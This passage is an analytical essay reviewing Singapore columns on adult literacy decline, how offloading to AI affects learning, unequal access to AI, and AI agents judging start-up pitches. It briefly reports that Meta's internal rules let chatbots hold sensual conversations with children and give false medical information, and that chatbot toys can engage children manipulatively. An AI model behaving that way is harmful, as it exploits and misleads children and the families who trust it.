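SkillsFuture credit is available from age 25, but the programme's support for more substantial training starts at 40. If literacy starts to decline by 34, that support comes at least six years later.

### Ageing or a difference between generations

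The age table alone cannot show that anyone lost a skill. In a single survey, 60-year-olds and 30-year-olds belong to different generations, so a lower score at 60 could come from ageing or from having had less schooling. Less schooling is a serious possibility in Singapore. The adult literacy rate rose from 52.6% in 1960 to 97.6% in 2021, according to a Straits Times report that NTU reposted as *Singapore improves in OECD ranking of adult skills*.

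The same report states that people aged 35 to 44 scored 21 points lower in literacy than their cohort had in an earlier survey, at 27 to 36. Adding those 21 points to their current 261 gives about 282, close to the 280 that people aged 25 to 34 score today. So the older group seems to have been just as literate at that age, and most of the current gap between the two groups looks like a real loss. This estimate is rough because the OECD leaves recent immigrants out of its cohort comparison. In numeracy, the oldest group scores 57 points below the youngest, but Singapore's Ministry of Education's *Actions to Address Average Score in Literacy Component for Singaporean Adults* (2025) says the survey found no age-related loss when it compared the same cohorts. The numeracy gap must therefore come mainly from differences between generations.

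In that reply to Parliament, the Education Minister gave three likely reasons for the overall pattern. Younger cohorts had better schooling, skills atrophy when people use them less after leaving school, and some skills become obsolete at work. Better schooling for younger cohorts cannot explain why the same cohort did worse eight years later. Nor can obsolescence alone, because a reading test measures how well people read, whatever their employers need. That leaves atrophy, which SkillsFuture Singapore also gave as the explanation when the results came out. IAL adds that the literacy test was in English, which is not the main language many Singaporeans use at home or in some workplaces. If the numeracy questions demanded less English, this would help explain why literacy fell and numeracy did not.

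Comparing two surveys still cannot rule out the effect of a change between them that affected everyone. For instance, participants in the first survey could choose a paper test, while everyone in the second used a tablet. The switch to tablets is unlikely to explain the result, since numeracy scores rose even though that test was also taken on tablets. Generative AI is even less likely to explain it, because ChatGPT came out when the second survey was already under way.

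### Whether unused skills fade

The best way to test how skills change with age is to examine the same people twice. *Age and cognitive skills* (Hanushek, Kinne and colleagues, 2025) does this with data from Germany, which retested 3,263 of its PIAAC participants after three and a half years. The retest showed that literacy rises until about age 46 and then dips slightly, while numeracy peaks at 41 and declines more. The first survey alone had suggested that literacy in Germany falls steadily from the age of 20.

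The researchers then split workers into two halves by how often they read and calculated, on the job and at home, in tasks such as reading emails or working out a budget. Average skills did not decline at any age up to 65 in the half who did so more often, but declined from the mid-thirties in the other half.

That result depends on a standard and sensible correction for luck. Someone who has a good day at the first test will usually do worse at the second, even without losing any skill, and a bad day has the opposite effect. Frequent users of a skill tend to have high first scores, so without the correction they appear to lose numeracy after 40.

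The study also cannot prove that practice maintains skills, because people whose reading is improving may move into jobs that involve more of it. When Hanushek and colleagues allowed for occupation, education, age and sex, the link between use and literacy shrank by about half. Germany also fared better than Singapore in the OECD's comparison. Germans aged 27 to 34 had gained literacy since the first survey, while Singaporeans of that age had lost it. If disuse explains this difference, Singaporeans' English reading must drop more after they leave school than Germans' reading does, but nobody has yet followed individual Singaporeans to find out.

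Lim's call for more support is sound, but these findings suggest that courses are only part of the support workers need. A worker who returns from a course to a job with nothing to read will probably lose the benefit. In the German data, keeping a skill was linked about twice as strongly to using it at work as to using it at home. In Lim's own interviews, too, the families who coped best in the pandemic had jobs that kept them in practice. Employers could therefore do as much by giving staff more demanding reading and writing as by sending them on courses. Generative AI makes it tempting to hand those tasks to a chatbot instead. The German tests took place years before ChatGPT, so they give reason to worry about that habit but don't measure its effect.

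## 2025 to 2026: when not to use AI, and who gains from it

In August 2025 Lim turned her worry about unused skills into advice for schools. *How not to use AI is a skill Singapore must master*, which SMU reposted, responds to the National Day Rally, the Prime Minister's main annual speech. In the speech, Lawrence Wong spoke of geopolitical strife, economic uncertainty, climate change and technological disruption. Lim focuses on technological disruption and asks what education must do at each stage of life, from pre-school to retraining at work, to keep AI from widening social divides.

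### Pre-school children and chatbots

Lim begins with pre-schoolers because she and the sociologist Jean Yeung Wei-Jun had found that young children in lower-income homes tend to spend longer on digital devices without supervision. They described the results in *Mind the gap* (The Straits Times, 2021), using data collected in 2018 and 2019 from a nationally representative sample of 5,017 Singaporean children aged six and under. Children in rental flats, the public housing for the poorest households, spent 4 hours 28 minutes a week on devices such as computers, tablets and smartphones, while those in private condominiums and houses spent 1 hour 12 minutes. Among three- to six-year-olds, 34.2% of those whose mothers had at most secondary schooling used smartphones and tablets on their own, compared with 19.5% of those with university-educated mothers.

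The gap is large, but even in rental flats the average was under 40 minutes a day. Of the three- to six-year-olds in rental flats who had access to devices, 21.4% used them for learning every day, about twice the share in private housing. But 27% played games on them every day, almost four times the share in private housing. Children who used devices for longer tended to score lower in early reading and maths, especially when parents were absent for at least half the time. The devices may not have caused the lower scores, because the children in rental flats also had far fewer books and were less likely to have parents who read to them.

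SingTeach (2025) reports a newer Singapore study that again found heavy screen use to be more common in lower-income homes. Both studies measured screen time, not what young children do with chatbots. For the latter, Lim relies on a Reuters report from the week before her column, published in Dawn as *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025). An internal Meta document of more than 200 pages allowed the company's chatbots to hold romantic or "sensual" conversations with children and to produce false medical information. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Lim does not mention that Meta removed the passages on romance with children after Reuters asked about them.

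Meta later limited teenagers to chatbots focused on education and creativity, according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025). Such limits work only if the company knows the user's age, and it would probably mistake a five-year-old on a parent's phone for an adult. Lim has good reason to distrust companies' own rules, since Meta's legal and policy staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules that Reuters found.

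She wants pre-schools and childcare centres to advise parents on apps, toys and parental controls, with more money from technology companies. In 2021 she and Yeung also proposed lending poorer families tablets loaded with good material. Lending tablets may suit these families better than advice. Yeung and Lim attributed part of the gap in supervision to richer parents having more time, and advice does not give parents who work shifts more free time.

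### What offloading does to learning

Once children start school, Lim wants them to learn when and why to use AI, and when and why not to. Difficult concepts take effort to master, she argues, so "offloading critical learning tasks to AI impedes their intellectual development". Researchers call handing a mental task to a tool cognitive offloading. Teachers need training to explain this to pupils. Lim praises the Smart Nation Educator Fellowship, which trains technology-minded teachers in each school, but wants other teachers to have room to experiment and share what they learn. Above all, she wants teaching to determine how schools use AI. Tan Eng Chye, president of the National University of Singapore, takes the same view, as Jung (2026) reported in *Don't outsource your thinking to AI, NUS president warns*.

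Lim does not say which learning tasks are critical, and she cites no experiment. The best-known experiment is in Bastani, Bastani and colleagues' *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), which a leading journal published in 2025. It involved nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey. After a maths lesson, some pupils practised with their textbooks and notes, some with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and some with a version that gave hints and withheld the answers. All then sat an exam without help.

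During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those with textbooks, and pupils with the tutor version scored 127% higher. In the exam, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the textbook group, while those who had used the tutor version did about as well as the textbook group. Dolan (2026) explains in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch* that most users of the ordinary chatbot had just asked for the answer.

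Part of the damage may have come from wrong answers, because the ordinary chatbot was right only 51% of the time. The researchers had given the tutor version the correct solutions, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of withholding answers from the benefit of accuracy. Current models would get nearly all such problems right, which would also make copying more tempting.

Accuracy is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In randomised trials with 1,222 participants, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) found that AI help improved people's work in maths and reading while they had it. Afterwards, they did worse on their own and gave up more often.

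Contractor and Reyes (2026) found a benefit from AI in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College, in the United States, up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. Students in half of the rooms could use AI. On a test taken without AI straight afterwards, these students answered 63.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 56.3% for the others. A week later they were still about four percentage points ahead, though that smaller gap could more easily be due to chance.

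These students mostly asked the chatbot to explain things. About 9% of the AI users had it do the work for them, and their essays earned much higher marks than those of students without AI. A week later, when everyone wrote unaided, that advantage was gone. This fits Lim's warning, but that group was only about six students, who had chosen for themselves how to use the tool.

Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other experiments in which learners used AI and then took a test without it. The average effect was a gain of 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. Many of those experiments used specially designed tutors, so the average is weak evidence about a pupil using ChatGPT alone. It is evidence against any general claim that AI harms learning, but it doesn't refute Lim's narrower claim about offloading.

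Unlike the Middlebury students, pupils doing homework usually have a reason to finish early. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) covers 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils over 30 months. After pupils began using AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and the time they spent on homework fell by 30%, but their scores in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. The losses were concentrated among the roughly 80% of users who finished unusually fast with high marks, a sign that AI had done the homework. Users who spent as long on homework as classmates who didn't use AI lost little.

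The researchers compared changes in the marks of pupils who had taken up AI with changes among those who had not yet, rather than running a controlled trial. A pupil who was losing interest in school might start using AI at about the same time, and the whole decline would then count as an effect of AI. The size of the losses is therefore less certain than their direction, which agrees with the experiment in Turkey.

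### A rule that pupils could follow

The evidence supports a more specific rule than Lim's: pupils should not let AI do the step that a lesson is meant to teach, at least until they have tried it themselves. A ten-year-old learning to add fractions should add them unaided and may then ask AI why an answer was wrong. A sixteen-year-old loses little by letting AI do the same sum in a physics problem. Because the rule depends on the purpose of the exercise, teachers have to set it task by task.

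Pupils cannot easily set it for themselves. In Turkey, those who used the ordinary chatbot thought they had learned as much as their classmates, according to Dolan, but they did worse in the exam. Pupils who rely on feeling that they have understood will notice the harm too late.

Lim asks teachers to tell pupils about the danger, but it is less clear that this is enough. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that steered learners towards using the same AI tool more actively, and later test scores rose in four of them. Two of the six relied on written guidance, the method closest to Lim's. Scores rose by 0.22 standard deviations in one, while students in the other pasted fewer questions into the chatbot but did no better in the exam. Requiring students to take notes helped, as did the tutor in Turkey that withheld answers.

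Another approach is to build the reminder into the tool. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an online experiment with fraction arithmetic, found that people offloaded less to an AI assistant when feedback prompted them to reflect on their own thinking. Schools can also base marks on unaided tests in class instead of homework, so that pupils who care only about marks have a reason to do the practice themselves rather than outsource it.

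None of these experiments followed young children, and most measured learning over days or weeks. They support Lim on maths exercises and essays, but a claim about "intellectual development" is much broader.

### Paid models and unequal gains

Lim asks whether AI will be "a leveller or a divider" for university students. Companies charge for their more advanced models, so she worries that students from poorer families will be at a disadvantage as AI enters projects and assessments. This is a fair concern about marks, because if one student uses a much better model than another, their marks will partly reflect what each could pay. A university can deal with that by giving everyone the same model or by assessing some work without AI.

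The concern is weaker for learning. The Chinese pupils mostly used chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek, according to The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost*. These chatbots are free and were good enough to do the homework. A subscription to a stronger model might only have made outsourcing easier. None of the experiments described above compared students on free and paid models, so they don't show how much a subscription is worth.

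Poorer students aren't necessarily using AI less, either. Times Higher Education's *Low-income students more likely to submit AI admissions essays* (2026) reports on a review of tens of thousands of essays sent to a selective college. A family that cannot afford a private admissions coach may find a free chatbot especially useful. But applicants who rely on it could end up worse off if admissions readers learn to discount polished prose.

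AI's effect on gaps in ability is mixed. Strömberg and colleagues found that the losses in China were especially large among high-achieving pupils, so AI may have narrowed the gap there by making the best pupils do worse, which is not the levelling Lim wants. At Middlebury the gains came mainly in the middle of the range. Contractor and Reyes also cite a study in which adults with less education kept some of their gains from AI on a later task without it.

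Students' confidence may also affect who gains from AI. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), students who doubted their ability used AI more for help with mathematical proofs, and those who sent the chatbot more messages did worse in exams taken without it. Struggling students may ask for more help, so the low marks do not show that the chatbot held them back. Still, equal access would not solve this problem, because the students most likely to rely on AI may also be those who most need the practice. They could benefit more from a tool with limits. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a study of disadvantaged students, concludes that AI mentoring can help them manage their own learning when it is designed not to supply answers.

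### Internships and the return of connections

Lim also worries about fairness after university. She cites the American academic Toby Stuart's warning that AI-written essays and job applications will make it harder for organisations to identify the best candidates, so they will fall back on connections and pedigree. She concludes that Singapore must equalise access to internships and traineeships as well as to AI.

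Stuart's warning is a prediction, and Lim offers no figures to show that employers are already behaving this way. The reasoning is plausible, though, because a good cover letter is weaker evidence of effort and skill once anyone can produce one in a minute. Employers could respond by testing candidates in person, which would be fairer than asking a colleague for a name but would take more time.

Internships help because a supervisor who has watched a student work for three months does not need a cover letter to judge that student. But companies also choose interns from written applications and through contacts. If they keep doing so, well-connected students will get the internships first and the jobs afterwards. To prevent this, universities would have to allocate at least some places themselves and pay students who cannot afford to work for little or nothing. The government-funded traineeships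 that began in October 2025 help after graduation.

### AI agents as judges of start-ups

Investors rely on connections too. In her column of 17 December 2025 in The Business Times, Lim cites research showing that in about a third of venture capital deals, the investor and the founder went to the same university. Companies founded by women receive less than 5% of venture capital worldwide, although they often earn higher returns. She asks whether AI could make selection fairer, using evidence from the Lee Kuan Yew Global Business Plan Competition, which SMU runs for start-ups from universities around the world.

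The experiment began in 2023, when Valuer.AI, a platform for scouting start-ups, picked out Medea Biopharma, a German entry that 200 human judges had passed over. Medea won its category. For the next competition, in 2025, SMU set up the DueAI Challenge. Sze Tiam Lin, a licensing adviser at the university, developed it, according to SMU's *Shaping Tomorrow's Cities* (2025). Fourteen start-ups built AI agents (programs that carry out a task with little supervision) to assess the slides in which entrants pitched their businesses. More than 230 human judges also assessed the entries. The competition chose 60 finalists from over 1,500 submissions.

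SMU scored the agents on how far their top picks overlapped with those of the human judges, whether they gave clear reasons backed by evidence, and whether they could find promising start-ups that the judges had missed. Several agents flagged start-ups that the judges had eliminated, and three of the eight that reached the grand final came from this group.

Lim says the agents "could not yet pick winners", but gives neither the overlap figures nor a reason. The statement is hard to interpret because an agent that disagreed with the judges scored low on overlap even if the judges were wrong, and it will take years to find out which of the start-ups succeed as businesses. A pitch deck also leaves out much of what an investor wants to know, such as whether the founders can keep a team together.

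The trial gives some support to human–AI complementarity, the claim that people and AI together decide better than either does alone. Without the agents' second look, three of the eight grand finalists would have been eliminated. But a new panel of human judges might also have rescued some good entries, since any quick review of 1,500 pitches will miss a few. Lim does not say how many start-ups the agents flagged in total, and three finalists would be far more impressive from five suggestions than from 300.

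Her claim about bias has less support. She says the agents revealed blind spots that can stem from unconscious bias, and SMU's summary of The Business Times column goes further, crediting them with reducing bias. To show this, SMU would have to compare the founders the judges chose with those the agents rescued, by sex, university and country, but the column includes no such comparison. The three overlooked start-ups show that the judges made mistakes, but those mistakes could have come from tiredness rather than prejudice. Agents rewarded for agreeing with the judges could even learn the judges' prejudices.

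One sensible feature of the arrangement was that the agents could bring a rejected start-up back for another look, so a false alarm wasted only a little of someone's reading time. Lim moves from this to AI in public services, including a police system that finds hidden connections between crime reports. A false alarm from that system may bring an innocent person under suspicion. She rightly asks for closer scrutiny of such systems, and for students to learn to question them, but success in a business competition is little evidence of how safe they are.

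### The Jakarta keynote and the 2026 forum

In early 2026 Lim gave the keynote at a technology conference for more than 200 high school educators in Jakarta. According to SMU, she warned that the chatbot toys she had mentioned in August can use what a child says to engage the child in manipulative ways. She asked schools to teach children's digital rights and to make ethics part of design from the start, as a "compass" for innovation. She also said that careers were becoming less predictable, so universities should prepare students to change direction several times in their working lives. SMU's account doesn't cite any study of how children respond to these toys, though the risk she describes warrants research.

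On 1 April she moderated a panel at The Straits Times Education Forum with the Education Minister, Desmond Lee; Raghav Gupta of OpenAI; and SMU's provost, Alan Chan. Lee described a senior lawyer who can tell whether a submission drafted by AI will persuade a particular judge. He said it would be a big mistake to conclude that lawyers no longer need rigorous training, according to SMU's *Framing the inclusion of AI in higher education* (2026). Contractor and Reyes cite some evidence for his view, a study of patent lawyers in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior lawyers but not of junior ones. Chan feared that students without the fundamentals would follow each new tool without questioning its value, SMU (2026) reported.

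Lee also announced a committee to steer the use of AI across Singapore's universities, polytechnics and the Institute of Technical Education, the country's main vocational college. He chairs it, and the heads of those institutions are members, according to Tabla's *New Committee to Lead Systemic AI Integration in Schools* (2026). The ministry will pay for research on AI in teaching. Pupils will first learn basic AI concepts in Primary 4, when they are about ten, under strict supervision.

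Much of this resembles what Lim had recommended, but nothing suggests that her columns caused it. The teachers' fellowship already existed when she praised it, and the minister's warning against using AI as a shortcut was common by then. Close supervision at ten is a reasonable precaution, but the teenagers in Turkey copied answers from an ordinary chatbot during class, so it also matters which tool pupils use. Research on older students cannot show that ten is the right age to start.

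Lim had repeated her case, based on the PIAAC results, for retraining adults earlier. The main new offer at the forum was a substantial rebate, from late 2026, on AI modules for alumni of the institutions of higher learning. The rebate should help graduates who want to catch up, but it does nothing for people who never attended one of those institutions, including many of the older adults whose skills are weakest. Tabla reports no help with the cost of the paid models that Lim feared would divide students.
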